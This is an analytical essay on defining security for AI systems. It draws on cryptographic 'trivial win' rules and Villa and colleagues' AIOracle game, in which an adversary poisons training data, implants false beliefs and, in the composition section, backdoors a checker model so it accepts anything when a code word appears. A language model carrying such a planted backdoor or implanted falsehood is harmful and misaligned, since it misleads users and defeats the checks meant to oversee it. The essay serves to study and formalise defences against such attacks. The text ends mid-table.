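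The original model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.534 such words after a false claim and 0.007 after a true one. The researchers then trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about a different false claim. Copies averaged 0.006 after the claim they were trained on, about the same as the original model after a true claim, and 0.324 after the false claims implanted in other copies. The training removed nearly all signs of falsity for the implanted claim but left much of the effect for other false claims.

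The training also made the model more likely to accept invented things as real. When asked whether things such as the made-up "Ondari River" were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" a probability of less than 1% on average, while the trained copies gave it 34%. The copies still recognized real things as well as before, so a developer who checked only whether a model still knew true facts could miss the change.

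A low count does not prove that a model believes a claim, since the model could register doubt in words that are not on the list. It also does not guarantee that the model will defend the claim. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to accept any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. False statements placed there produced hardly any words of falsity, but after two rebuttals the model still asserted them in only 47% of conversations. The count did not predict which claims the model would keep asserting. A version with further training kept asserting slightly more of them, and in that version a higher count was associated with abandoning the claim.

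### Which success a definition should count

An attack can succeed by one test and fail by another on the same model, so a report that it succeeded could mean any of several results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the false capitals succeeded almost completely when measured by the direct test, but hardly at all when measured by the card the program picked. A person who wants a chatbot to name a fake hot-dog champion needs only the direct answer. A propagandist would gain more if the claim turned up in briefings without anyone asking about it, as the arson story did.

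A security definition has to choose which of these results counts as a win for the attacker. If the false answer alone is enough, a win is easy to check, but the model that scored 10.8% after correction would count as fully repaired. Requiring the claim to survive challenge would exclude many blatant falsehoods, probably including the flying elephants. Villa and colleagues leave the choice to a validity predicate, a test of whether a result is correct, useful and harmless given the prompt and the context. The test applies to what a model produces, so a false claim that looks true inside the model doesn't count as a win until it affects an answer.

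## Trivial wins in cryptography

An answer can fail every test of correctness and still not count as a win for the attacker, because a security game may exclude the win as trivial. Villa and colleagues exclude the flying elephants this way. They took the idea from encryption, where designers want to give the adversary as much power as possible without giving it the answer.

### The chosen-ciphertext game

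In public-key encryption, anyone can use a public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, but only the holder of the matching secret key can turn it back. An attacker may be able to send ciphertexts of its own to the key's holder and learn something from the response, such as an error message. The chosen-ciphertext game takes a pessimistic view of this and lets the adversary have whole ciphertexts decrypted. In the version that Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues (2020) give in *Revisiting (R)CCA Security and Replay Protection*, written here with a coin flip, it goes like this:

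1. A program called the challenger makes a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary submits any ciphertexts it likes, and the challenger decrypts them.
3. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts m₀ for heads or m₁ for tails, and gives the adversary the result, c*, which is called the challenge.
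4. The adversary submits more ciphertexts. The challenger decrypts all of them except c*, to which it replies only with the word "test".
5. The adversary says which message c* hides, and wins if it is right.

The messages must have equal length because a ciphertext usually reveals the length of its message. An adversary that could choose the word "yes" and a novel as its two messages would win by checking the length of c*.

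As with the locked box, the adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus 0.5. Suppose step 4 made no exception for c*. The adversary could then submit c* and get back the message the challenger had encrypted. It would win with probability 1 (ignoring rare decryption errors), an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the highest possible. This would work against every working scheme, so no scheme could meet the definition, as *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) points out. With the exception, the same adversary gets the reply "test" whichever message c* encrypts. It has to guess, so its advantage is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

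Removing step 4 would also prevent this win, but the game would then miss a real weakness. Some schemes hide a message by combining it with a secret string of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. Against such a scheme, the adversary chooses 0000 and 1111 as its messages, flips the last bit of c* and submits the result, which the challenger decrypts because it differs from c*. The reply is 0001 or 1110, which reveals whether c* hides 0000 or 1111. With a well-designed scheme, decrypting the altered ciphertext would return an error or something unrelated.

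| What the adversary does in step 4 | Advantage against a well-designed scheme | Advantage against the bit-flipping scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Submits nothing and guesses | 0 | 0 |
| Submits c*, with no ban | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Submits c*, with the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Submits c* with its last bit flipped, with the ban | About 0 | 0.5 |

Only the altered ciphertext in the last row tells a good scheme from a bad one.

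### Wins that correctness makes inevitable

The adversary that submits c* exploits correctness, the property that decrypting an encrypted message gives the message back. Every encryption scheme must have this property. In *Onion-AE*, Rogaway and Zhang (2018) build a general rule on it by discounting a win to the extent that the system's correctness makes it inevitable. If the adversary could have predicted a reply just by knowing that the system works, it learns nothing about this particular system from the reply.

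Rogaway and Zhang developed the rule for onion encryption, the method behind the anonymity network Tor. A user wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer, so the message emerges at the last one. In Rogaway and Zhang's game, the adversary must tell real onion encryption from an imitation that returns random strings at every relay but the last, where it reports a failure. The adversary can have a message encrypted for three relays and pass the result, unaltered, through all three. If the message comes out, the encryption is real. This works against every scheme, because a usable scheme must deliver the message.

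Now suppose the adversary flips some bits between the first and second relays, and flips the same bits back between the second and third. With Tor's relay protocol, the message still comes out, so the adversary can again tell the real thing from the imitation. This win counts because correctness only constrains what happens to data that is passed along unaltered. A scheme could respond to the alteration by reporting a failure at the last relay, and Rogaway and Zhang prove that an existing proposal for improving Tor does so almost every time. They add that their result does not show Tor to be insecure in practice, since Tor also encrypts the links between relays, which stops this attack.

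Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, states the test more formally. Let T be the record of all questions and replies so far, and x the adversary's next question. Then:

withhold the reply to x if there is exactly one y such that some correct scheme could produce T, then x, then y

If c* is an encryption of m₀, every correct scheme must decrypt it to m₀, so the challenger withholds the reply. If the adversary submits c* with a bit flipped, one correct scheme might return an error and another an altered message. Correctness doesn't determine the reply in this case, so the challenger gives it to the adversary. Rogaway also requires that the test for withholding a reply be quick to compute from the record, since otherwise the adversary might be unable to tell that its question was improper.

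The rule depends on how fully the designers have described a working system. Rogaway and Zhang also wanted a definition for onion schemes in which each relay detects tampering immediately. The imitation then returns an error at every relay, so the adversary can recognise it by passing data unaltered through a single relay. This win is as trivial as the earlier one, but the rule did not discount it because their original correctness condition covered only the output at the end of the chain. They had to write a stronger condition that also specifies what each relay must output.

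### Exclusion, penalty and silencing

Having decided which wins are trivial, a designer still has to write this into the rules. Rogaway describes three ways of doing so, and credits the names of the first two to Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz:

- **Exclusion** limits the definition to adversaries that never make the forbidden move. A scheme is secure if none of those adversaries gains a significant advantage.
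- **Penalty** lets the adversary do what it likes. When the game is over, a final procedure examines the record and denies the adversary credit if it made the forbidden move.
- **Silencing** acts during the game. The adversary may ask the forbidden question, but it receives a blank symbol in place of the answer. Cryptographers call whatever answers the adversary's questions an oracle, so the full name is oracle silencing.

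The reply "test" in step 4 is a simple form of silencing. In Rogaway's early work with Zhang, the oracle withheld only the one reply and kept answering later queries. In the later version, once the oracle has withheld a reply, it answers no more queries for the rest of the game.

Exclusion, penalty and withholding the reply can score the same adversary differently. Suppose an adversary has a real attack that succeeds in 80% of games. In one game out of ten, chosen at random, it also submits c*, though its attack doesn't need the reply. Exclusion disqualifies the adversary, so none of its wins count. Under penalty, it keeps only its wins in the other nine games, so it wins 72% of all games and has an advantage of 0.22. If the challenger withholds only the reply to c*, the adversary still wins 80% of games and has an advantage of 0.30. The difference is harmless here because someone could rewrite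 the adversary so that it never submits c*, and its advantage would then be 0.30 under all three.

Rogaway accepts that it should be possible to rewrite a silencing definition in one of the other two styles, but he prefers silencing because it combines well with the correctness rule. Designers normally list the forbidden moves by intuition, and for onion encryption the list is long. Rogaway and Zhang wrote it out and found the resulting game too hard to understand and too easy to get wrong. With automatic silencing, the designer writes two simple games of about six lines of code each and the correctness condition, and the rule determines which replies to withhold. However, the rule gives no procedure for finding those replies, so Rogaway and Zhang had to convert their simple games into the complicated kind before they could prove a scheme secure.

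### Four versions of one ban

Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz examined how much the wording matters in the chosen-ciphertext game, which has the simple rule that the adversary may not have the challenge decrypted. They compared four definitions, which enforce this rule by either exclusion or penalty and apply it either in step 4 only or in both steps 2 and 4.

A ban in step 2 can matter even though the challenger has not yet produced c*, because the adversary can submit a ciphertext that later turns out to be the challenge. The adversary has the public key, so it can encrypt m₀ itself, and if the scheme has few possible ciphertexts for each message, the challenger may produce the same one. An exclusion rule that covers both steps disqualifies any adversary that takes this risk, even if the coincidence almost never happens, while a penalty rule penalizes it only in the games where the coincidence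 occurs.

Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found that the four definitions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption, so a scheme can be secure under one and insecure under another. They are equivalent for key encapsulation, a relative of public-key encryption in which the scheme itself generates a random key to send. The adversary has no m₀ and m₁ to choose, so the challenger could hand over c* at the start, leaving no earlier stage where the definitions could differ.

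Cryptographers used the chosen-ciphertext game for years before anyone pointed this out. When the banned move is less clear-cut, people have many more chances to write different rules while believing they agree.

### Banning too little or too much

Forbidding only c* can make a harmless feature look like a serious flaw. Badertscher and colleagues describe a secure scheme whose designer appends to every ciphertext a bit that the decryption program ignores. The adversary flips that bit in c*, submits the result for decryption and gets the hidden message back, for an advantage of 0.5. The scheme is still good for sending confidential messages. Rogaway and Zhang's rule would not discount this win, because correctness doesn't require a scheme to ignore part of its ciphertext.

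Badertscher and colleagues instead argue that a definition should be as weak as possible while still guaranteeing that its application is secure, because an unnecessarily strong definition can push designers towards slower schemes or stronger mathematical assumptions. They specify the application separately, as an ideal channel. In the ideal channel for confidential messages, an attacker learns only the length of each message. The attacker can deliver a message again or insert a new one, but cannot make the new message depend on the hidden contents of another.

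In 2003 Ran Canetti, Hugo Krawczyk and Jesper Nielsen proposed a more lenient game, in which the challenger replies "test" to any ciphertext that decrypts to m₀ or m₁. The scheme with the extra bit passes. Badertscher and colleagues show that this ban is too broad when there are only a few possible messages. If users only ever send "yes" or "no", every valid ciphertext in step 4 decrypts to m₀ or m₁, so the adversary learns almost nothing from its questions. A scheme can therefore pass even if it lets an attacker turn an encrypted "yes" into a "no".

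Canetti, Krawczyk and Nielsen also proposed a middle course, in which the challenger withholds its reply if the submitted ciphertext is equivalent to c*. The scheme's designer may choose what "equivalent" means, provided that equivalent ciphertexts decrypt to the same result. Everyone assumed that this was more lenient than banning c* alone, and Badertscher and colleagues disproved it with a deliberately odd scheme:

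1. When the scheme generates its keys, it secretly picks one ciphertext to be faulty. Decrypting the faulty ciphertext gives an error half the time.
2. Outsiders don't know which ciphertext is faulty, and users almost never come across it. The scheme is therefore still correct, and still secure when the ban covers c* alone.
3. The designer's notion of equivalence has to work for every possible secret key, and any freshly made ciphertext is the faulty one under some key. Two decryptions of a faulty ciphertext can give different results.
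4. No fresh ciphertext is therefore equivalent even to itself. The ban never applies to c*, so the adversary may submit c* and have it decrypted.

The trivial win is possible again, so a definition meant to be lenient rejects a scheme that the strict one accepts. The counterexample is artificial, and it disappears if decryption always gives the same result for the same ciphertext. But experts wrote the flawed definition, and they were trying to forbid only one well-understood move.

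Badertscher and colleagues propose a narrower ban, under which the challenger withholds a reply only if a checking program flags the ciphertext as related to c* and the ciphertext decrypts to the same message as c*. They prove that a scheme secure under this rule provides the ideal channel for a single confidential message, even when few messages are possible. Some other applications need stronger security. In an electronic election, an attacker who can resubmit somebody's encrypted vote may get it counted twice, so the ciphertext with the flipped extra bit, which is harmless in a private conversation, could be an attack. For systems that must filter out such copies, Badertscher and colleagues give two stricter definitions, one for filtering by the recipient and one for filtering by an outsider without the secret key.

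### Stolen keys and leaky partners

The chosen-ciphertext game has one obvious trivial win, but games for protocols that set up shared keys have several because the adversary can attack either party. Rogaway describes a game in which the adversary controls all communication between the parties, can ask for keys they have already agreed on, and can take over a party and learn everything it knows. The adversary then picks one key, receives either that key or a random string, and must say which it received.

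The adversary wins trivially if it asks for a party's key outright or takes over that party. Doing either to the party at the other end also works, because a correct protocol gives both parties the same key. Rogaway's definition calls a key "fresh" until one of these things happens, and does not count it as a win if the adversary identifies a key that is no longer fresh. He sees this as an example of a common technique, "lifting something unavoidable into a definition", in which the designer writes down what no protocol could prevent and then requires that the adversary be able to do nothing significant beyond it.

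Applying the rule requires knowing which two parties share a key, and this proved hard to define. Bellare and Rogaway first matched parties by comparing the messages each had sent and received. They then tried a more abstract method, but Rogaway regretted it almost immediately and other researchers later criticised it. Their third version gives each session an explicit identifier.

Trivial wins are even harder to identify in messaging apps, which change their keys during a conversation, a practice known as ratcheting. In one simple form, the app computes each new key by applying a hash function to the old one. A hash function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so someone who steals today's key cannot work out yesterday's, and old messages stay secret. *Analysis and Improvements of the Sender Keys Protocol for Group Messaging* (2023) calls this forward security. But the thief can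 also apply the hash function to compute tomorrow's key. Whether a win is trivial depends on whose secrets the adversary stole, when it stole them, and which messages users have exchanged since.

F. Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay (2019) sorted the trivial attacks on such protocols into two kinds. In direct leakage, the adversary gets the key from the participant whose key is under attack, or gets earlier secrets from which it can compute the key. Indirect leakage comes from the other participant. For example, an adversary who wants the key that Alice used for her fortieth message may only need to copy the contents of Bob's phone just before the message arrives, since the phone must be able to decrypt it. *Post-Compromise Security in Self-Encryption*, by Gwangbae Choi, Durak and Vaudenay, covers a device that encrypts data for its own later use, such as files in cloud storage. The device has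 no partner who could leak its secrets, but the paper still has to deal with leaks from the device itself. Durak also co-wrote the security definition for AI with Villa.

### When a trivial win becomes a real one

Designers sometimes forbid a move that some systems can withstand. Many encryption schemes need a nonce, a value such as a counter that the user must never repeat under the same key. The standard game for these schemes forbids the adversary from repeating a nonce, because doing so violates the instructions for using the scheme. A scheme could therefore satisfy the definition but fail completely when someone repeats a nonce by mistake. Rogaway notes that users and programmers do this alarmingly often, and the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi encryption exploited repeated nonces.

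Cryptographers responded with a stronger definition, which lets the adversary repeat nonces but not an entire encryption request. Some schemes meet this definition, so the win that the old rule discounted was avoidable. However, such a scheme must read the whole message before it produces the first bit of ciphertext, which is a problem for long messages on devices with little memory.

An adversary's win after stealing a key is not always trivial, because a protocol can regain security under certain conditions. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016) show this in *On post-compromise security* and give the first formal definitions of what a protocol can guarantee after such a theft. They acknowledge that security of any kind may seem impossible at that point. An adversary with a copy of everything on Alice's phone can do whatever the phone can do, so a designer might reasonably discount every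 later win.

The usual condition, according to *Analysis and Improvements of the Sender Keys Protocol for Group Messaging*, is that the adversary stays passive for a while. Alice's and Bob's phones make new keys from new random secrets. A thief who only listens to this exchange cannot compute the new keys, and the copied secrets go out of date. A thief who uses the copied secrets to impersonate Alice during the exchange will get the new keys in her place. The definition therefore counts a thief's win only if the thief did not interfere with the exchange.

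*Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) states the guarantee as a logical formula. With the names of the parties left out, it amounts to this:

if the session heals at time k, and the attacker learns the key of a message sent after k, then the attacker compromised the session again at some time after k

Suppose a thief copies Alice's phone just before message 11, and the session heals after message 14. The thief can read messages 11 to 14 without violating the guarantee, but reading message 15 violates it unless the thief has compromised the session again.

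Working software had this kind of recovery before the theory did. *How fast do you heal?* (Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023) credits the messaging protocol Signal with pioneering it, and compares protocols by how many messages a thief can read before the session heals. A rule that discounted every win after a theft would give the same score to a protocol that heals after one message and one that never heals.

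## A security game for AI that excludes planted answers

Villa and colleagues had to work out what a security game for AI would contain, because an AI system has no secret key to steal or ciphertext to decrypt. They define what an AI system is and what it means for one to work, then list what an attacker may do to it. Their term for the system, AIOracle, covers language models, chatbots, classifiers and agents.

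### From the source to an answer

The definition begins with the source, the set of all available data. No developer can use the whole of it. A procedure called GENERATE_DATA takes some of the source and formats it as a corpus, so the crawling, extraction and filtering that turn web pages into training text all belong to this step. LEARN trains a model on the corpus, and INFER uses the model to answer a question:

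corpusᵢ = GENERATE_DATAᵢ(source)

new model = LEARNᵢ(old model, corpusᵢ)

result = INFER(prompt, context, model)

The small i stands for the round of training. A chatbot that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training has three rounds, each with its own procedure for gathering data and its own procedure for learning from it. INFER brings the total to seven procedures. The prompt is the user's request, and the context is whatever else the system gives the model, such as the developer's instructions or a fetched web page.

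The validity predicate, φ, tests whether the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless, so φ rejects it.

Nobody can write φ as a program. Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), a version of the same paper with an added executive summary, says that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such a system. If one could, a developer would run it on every answer and hold back the bad ones. So nobody can run the security game on a real chatbot to get a score. People can still use the game to prove that one property follows from another, which is how cryptographers mostly use such games.

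### When a system counts as complete

Completeness requires a system to give valid results when nobody is attacking it. In Villa and colleagues' definition, the system trains on honest data, and an algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if, for every efficient B, its result is valid with probability at least p.

That last condition makes p different from an average score, because B could always ask the one question the system always gets wrong. A chatbot that answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly but never gets a certain date right would have a p of 0. B may also choose a misleading web page as the context, so even errors of the hot-dog kind count against completeness. p would be meaningful for a real chatbot only if B were limited to a stated range of questions and contexts, and the definition sets no such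 limit.

### What the adversary may do

The adversary can always read the source, and it always chooses the final prompt. A set called ATK lists the other powers it has in a particular game.

| Power | What the adversary can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| see_modelᵢ | Examine the model's parameters after round i | Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama, for the last round |
| inject_learnᵢ | Replace the corpus for round i | A supplier of training data |
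| black_box | Question the finished model before choosing the final prompt | A customer of a commercial chatbot such as Claude |
| inject_infer | Choose the context | Someone whose web page the chatbot fetches |

Villa and colleagues describe inject_learn as the power to add chosen text during training, but their game lets the adversary submit an entirely new corpus, with no limit on how much text it inserts, alters or deletes. The game therefore gives the same power to a person who posts 6,500 comments and a person who rewrites the whole corpus, although the experiments on dose suggest they would get very different results.

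### The elephant attack, line by line

The full game has 16 lines. The table shows the game for a chatbot with three rounds of training and an adversary whose only power is inject_learn, which it has in every round.

| Line | Rule | What happens in the elephant attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Start with an empty model and an empty memory for the adversary | |
| 3 | Repeat lines 4 to 8 for each round of training | There are three rounds |
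| 4 | Draw an honest corpus from the source | In this text, elephants walk |
| 5 | Show the adversary the current model if it has see_model for the previous round | It sees nothing |
| 6 | The adversary submits a corpus of its own | In this text, elephants fly |
| 7 | Put the honest corpus back if the adversary lacks inject_learn for this round | It has the power, so its own corpus stays |
| 8 | Train the model on the corpus that remains | The model learns that elephants can fly |
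| 9 | Show the adversary the finished model if it has see_model for the last round | It sees nothing |
| 10 | Let the adversary question the finished model if it has black_box | It asks nothing |
| 11 | The adversary chooses a context and a prompt | It chooses "Can elephants fly?" |
| 12 | Empty the context if the adversary lacks inject_infer | The context is empty |
| 13 | The model produces a result | "Yes, elephants can fly." |
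| 14 | If φ accepts the result, return 0: the adversary loses | φ rejects it, so the game continues |
| 15 | If ψ is true of the record of the game, return 0: the adversary loses | ψ is true, so the adversary loses |
| 16 | Otherwise return 1: the adversary wins | The game never gets this far |

The triviality predicate ψ works in the penalty style, in which the adversary plays freely and afterwards loses credit for trivial wins. Villa and colleagues also give a simpler game without ψ, in which the adversary can examine the finished model and choose the prompt and context but cannot change the training data.

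The adversary's task is easier because it chooses the prompt in line 11. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned blatant falsehoods when questioned, but the adversary needs only one prompt that produces the false answer, and it has no reason to include a challenge in that prompt.

In lines 4 to 7, the adversary swaps the corpus after GENERATE_DATA has finished, so its text never passes through the filters in GENERATE_DATA. This describes a dishonest data supplier well, but it fits a person posting comments on blogs less well. That person changes the web before the crawler arrives, which in this game would mean changing the source, and the adversary can only read the source. Better filters in GENERATE_DATA would also not count in the developer's favor, though the same filters would count if the developer moved them into LEARN.

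### Scoring the attack

The adversary's advantage is its chance of winning minus the rate at which the system may fail without an attack:

advantage = P(game returns 1) − (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.95, so the baseline is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Suppose also that after the planting, the model gives an invalid answer about elephants 98% of the time. Without line 15, the adversary wins whenever that happens, so its advantage is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. If ψ is always true, line 15 cancels every win, so the adversary's advantage is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05.

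A system is secure, for a given set of powers and a given ψ, if no efficient adversary has an advantage above a small number ε. If ψ is always true, every system is secure by this definition. A model whose training data contained a backdoor that turned 98% of its answers into gibberish would score −0.05, the same as the model with the flying elephants and a model on which both attacks had failed.

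Such a ψ would also lower an adversary's advantage when the adversary gains more power. Suppose an adversary that can only query the finished model finds a prompt that makes the model fail in 40% of games, giving the adversary an advantage of 0.35. If the adversary can also change the training data, and ψ is true whenever an adversary can do so, the advantage of the same attack drops to −0.05. A claim that a system is secure against data poisoning therefore means little without a stated ψ.

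Villa and colleagues do not supply a security game that excludes planted answers. They say that ψ, the condition that marks a win as trivial, should depend on how the adversary changed the corpus in each round, and on the prompt, context and result. They also say that ψ is always false when the adversary has no power over training, so every win counts in those games.

Any formula for ψ has to compare the adversary's corpus with the honest one to judge what the adversary changed, but the adversary does not see the honest corpus in line 6. If GENERATE_DATA picks its pages partly at random, an adversary that wants to add only one sentence cannot do so, because it has to submit a complete corpus without knowing what the rest should contain. ψ would then find differences throughout the corpus. This is probably an oversight, since the paper elsewhere describes an attacker who intercepts the data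 and modifies it. Giving the adversary the honest corpus in line 6 would fix it.

### Why φ is not enough

The test in line 14 takes only the prompt, the context and the result. In the flying elephants example, the prompt is "Can elephants fly?", the context is empty, and the result is "Yes, elephants can fly." All three would be the same if the model had learned the claim from a children's story that nobody planted, or had made it up. Only the corpora contain evidence of the planting, so a rule that treats planted answers differently needs access to the corpora.

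A designer could instead give φ the corpus and have it accept any answer that the corpus supports. This would handle the elephants in line 14, but φ would no longer test whether answers are correct, and a system could be complete while repeating every popular misconception on the web. Keeping φ and ψ separate lets the definition treat the elephant answer as wrong without counting it against the system.

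### An argument for the exclusion

Villa and colleagues do not spell out why the elephant win is trivial. The following argument is a reconstruction from their definitions and proofs:

1. A complete system must learn what its corpus says, since otherwise it could not answer correctly after training on an honest one.
2. The system has no access to the truth except through its corpus.
3. So if an adversary writes a corpus in which elephants fly, any complete system will answer that elephants can fly.
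4. φ rejects that answer.
5. So an adversary that controls training wins against every complete system, and without an exclusion no complete system would be secure.

The argument for excluding planted answers parallels the one for banning decryption of the challenge ciphertext, with completeness in place of correctness. A game that counted planted falsehoods as wins could not separate good systems from bad ones. Excluding them does not imply that they are harmless or rare.

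### The classifier with swapped labels

The best support for the claim that a complete system must follow its corpus is a proof that Villa and colleagues wrote to show that a strict form of confidentiality for training data conflicts with usefulness. The proof uses a classifier that learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

Confidentiality has a game of its own. The adversary supplies all but one of n labelled pictures, and two candidates for the last one. A coin flip decides which candidate goes into the corpus. The adversary examines the trained model and guesses which it was. Call its best possible advantage over a 50% guess δ. The proof then runs as follows:

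1. Start with n correctly labelled pictures and swap the labels one at a time, until every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat".
2. Each swap changes one item in the corpus. If it changed the model's answers much, the adversary could use those answers to guess which label had gone in. So one swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most 2δ, and all n swaps by at most 2nδ.
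3. The fully swapped corpus is exactly what an honest corpus would look like in a language where "dog" means cat. A system that is right with probability p in English must also be right with probability p in that language. By English standards, it is then right with probability at most 1 − p.
4. So the swaps lowered the probability of a correct English answer from at least p to at most 1 − p. This gives p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nδ, or p ≤ ½ + nδ.

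If δ is so small that nδ is close to zero, the classifier is hardly better than a coin flip. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality is incompatible with a useful system, but that depends on the sizes of n and δ. With 1,000 pictures and p = 0.95, the formula only requires δ to be at least 0.00045. The proof therefore does not rule out a classifier that is right 95% of the time while an adversary can guess its training labels correctly only 50.045% of the time.

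The comparison of the two languages is the important step for planted answers, and it doesn't depend on δ. An adversary with inject_learn can give the classifier a fully swapped corpus and then show it a cat. A p-complete classifier outputs "dog" with probability at least p, so without ψ the adversary's advantage is at least p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

| Completeness of the classifier (p) | Adversary's advantage without ψ is at least |
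|---|---|
| 0.50 (a coin flip) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

A developer could raise the classifier's security score only by making the classifier worse, and only a classifier that has learned nothing is safe. The win in this simplified setting is therefore trivial in the full cryptographic sense.

### Knowledge that does not come from the corpus

The proof assumes that the classifier's procedures do not depend on which word means cat. Villa and colleagues compare this assumption to the generic group model, in which cryptographers consider only algorithms that ignore how a mathematical object is written down. The assumption is reasonable for two arbitrary labels, but much less obviously so for a language model and claims about elephants.

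The definition of an AIOracle requires LEARN to use the corpus it receives, but doesn't specify how much the corpus must affect the model. A developer could privately train a model on clean text, store it inside LEARN, and have LEARN use the corpus only to adjust minor features such as punctuation. That system would be complete, and the elephant attack would fail against it even without ψ. The claim that every complete system must follow its corpus is therefore false if taken literally.

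One can reply that the private model had to learn from something, so the trick only moves the training outside the game. Changing the completeness requirement would be a better repair. An encryption scheme is correct only if it works for every possible message. Villa and colleagues require an AI system to work for only one source, the real one, and a system can do that with built-in answers. If it also had to work for a source describing a world of flying elephants, with a matching φ, it could not have the answer built in and would have to infer from its corpus which world it was in. The cat-and-dog proof uses this stronger requirement, in the form of equal performance in both languages.

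Real systems can also get facts after training. A chatbot with web search might find a zoology page and answer correctly despite its training. This can't happen in the game, because only the adversary supplies the context, and line 12 empties it if the adversary lacks inject_infer. The game also allows an adversary to control only some rounds of training. If it can poison only pretraining, the honest data used in fine-tuning may correct the model. The elephant example assumes the adversary controls every round, so there is no honest data to correct the model.

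### When the rest of the corpus disagrees

Swapping "cat" and "dog" in a set of labelled pictures leaves no clue that anything is wrong, but a language model's corpus has plenty of clues. If an adversary adds pages saying that elephants fly and leaves everything else in place, the model still trains on all the indirect evidence that they don't. An honest developer would not collect such a corpus in our world or in a world where elephants fly. Completeness concerns honest corpora, so it does not determine how a system should answer after training on this one.

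To restore the symmetry, an adversary would have to rewrite everything that bears on the lie. Krestnikov tried something close to this with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov then trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs. The models assigned the original a higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs, so they had no preference for the truth.

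The majority answer also prevailed when the falsehood was consistent. In the mathematics experiments, where a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false solution in 72.2% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90.4% when 80% were. An adversary that controls the whole corpus can choose which answer is in the majority.

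When Krestnikov built checks against other kinds of mathematics into the training problems, the smallest model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. For the 86-million-parameter model, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. In another test, mixing in correct problems of other kinds raised the smallest model's score on one type of problem from 35% to 56% when they made up a quarter of the data, though the benefit shrank when they made up half. The models are tiny, and Krestnikov found that comparing the probabilities of two solutions can exaggerate a preference for the truth. Still, the results are evidence that a model can learn whether a claim is true from text that does not mention it.

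A model may also learn which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions that carried one of two tags. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and the other marked definitions that contradicted them. The paper suggests that the model came to read the tags as something like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false", and absorbed later definitions accordingly. Slocum and colleagues cite this work, along with evidence that models resolve conflicts between claims by how often each appears. A model could use such signals only if the adversary had left them intact.

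The argument for the exclusion is therefore sound for an adversary that can write the entire corpus in every round, because no system could tell a complete and consistent forgery from the real thing. It does not apply to an adversary that can only add some text. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, models rarely gave the planted answer when a tenth of the passages on a fact were false, and gave it more often than not when nearly all were. Between those extremes, the result depended partly on the model and the training, which a security definition is supposed to measure. A game that gives both adversaries the same power and cancels their wins with the same ψ loses this information.

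### Combining two systems

Many AI products use one model to write answers and another to check them. Villa and colleagues call the writer the creative AIOracle and the checker the boring AIOracle. The writer proposes a result, the checker outputs "accept" or "reject", and the user gets either the proposed result or an empty reply. Each part has its own test, so the checker might be responsible for correctness, for instance, and the writer for usefulness.

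By their composition theorem, combining two complete and secure parts gives a complete and secure whole. Suppose each part is valid 95% of the time without an attack. The combination fails only if at least one part fails, so it is valid at least 90% of the time. Suppose also that no adversary has an advantage above 0.02 against either part. Under attack, each part then fails with probability at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, and the combination with probability at most 0.14. If the combination fails with probability 0.10 without an attack, the adversary's advantage against it is at most 0.04.

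The proof sketch needs an assumption that the paper does not state. If the writer produces a useful but false answer and the checker rightly rejects it, neither has failed at its own task, but the user gets an empty reply. The sums above hold only if φ accepts that empty reply, which is odd for a test of usefulness.

Each part also brings its own triviality predicate, and the theorem joins them with "or":

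ψ = ψ(checker) or ψ(writer)

A win against the combination is trivial if it is trivial for either part. Suppose an adversary plants the false claim that elephants fly in the writer's corpus, and the writer's ψ discounts that. The adversary also plants a backdoor in the checker's corpus, so that the checker accepts anything when the prompt contains a certain code word, and the checker's ψ does not discount that. When the adversary asks about elephants and includes the code word, the writer gives the false answer and the checker accepts it. This would count as a real break in a test of the checker alone, but as a trivial win in a test of the whole product, because the writer's exclusion covers it. A product with ten components would have all ten sets of exclusions.

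The "or" is broader than this example requires. When the checker is responsible for correctness, a false answer can reach the user only if the checker fails, so the designer could use the checker's ψ alone for false answers.

Adding a checker doesn't stop an adversary from planting the claim that elephants fly. Villa and colleagues expect the checker to be about as complex as the writer, and it also learns from a corpus. In the combined system, the first rounds of training produce the checker and the later rounds produce the writer. An adversary that can rewrite the corpus in every round will teach the false claim to both.

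### A developer who wants elephants to fly

In the paper's other elephant example, the developer has deliberately trained the model to say that elephants can fly. Villa and colleagues treat this as neither an attack nor a failure, because φ depends on the design objectives. They note that, without regulation, the developer decides what counts as true and ethical, and that companies or governments could choose objectives that include censorship or "an alternative truth".

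The user reads the same sentence in every row of this table, but the game handles it differently each time.

| Why the system says that elephants can fly | φ | ψ | Result of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wants it to | Accepts | Never consulted | The adversary loses at line 14 |
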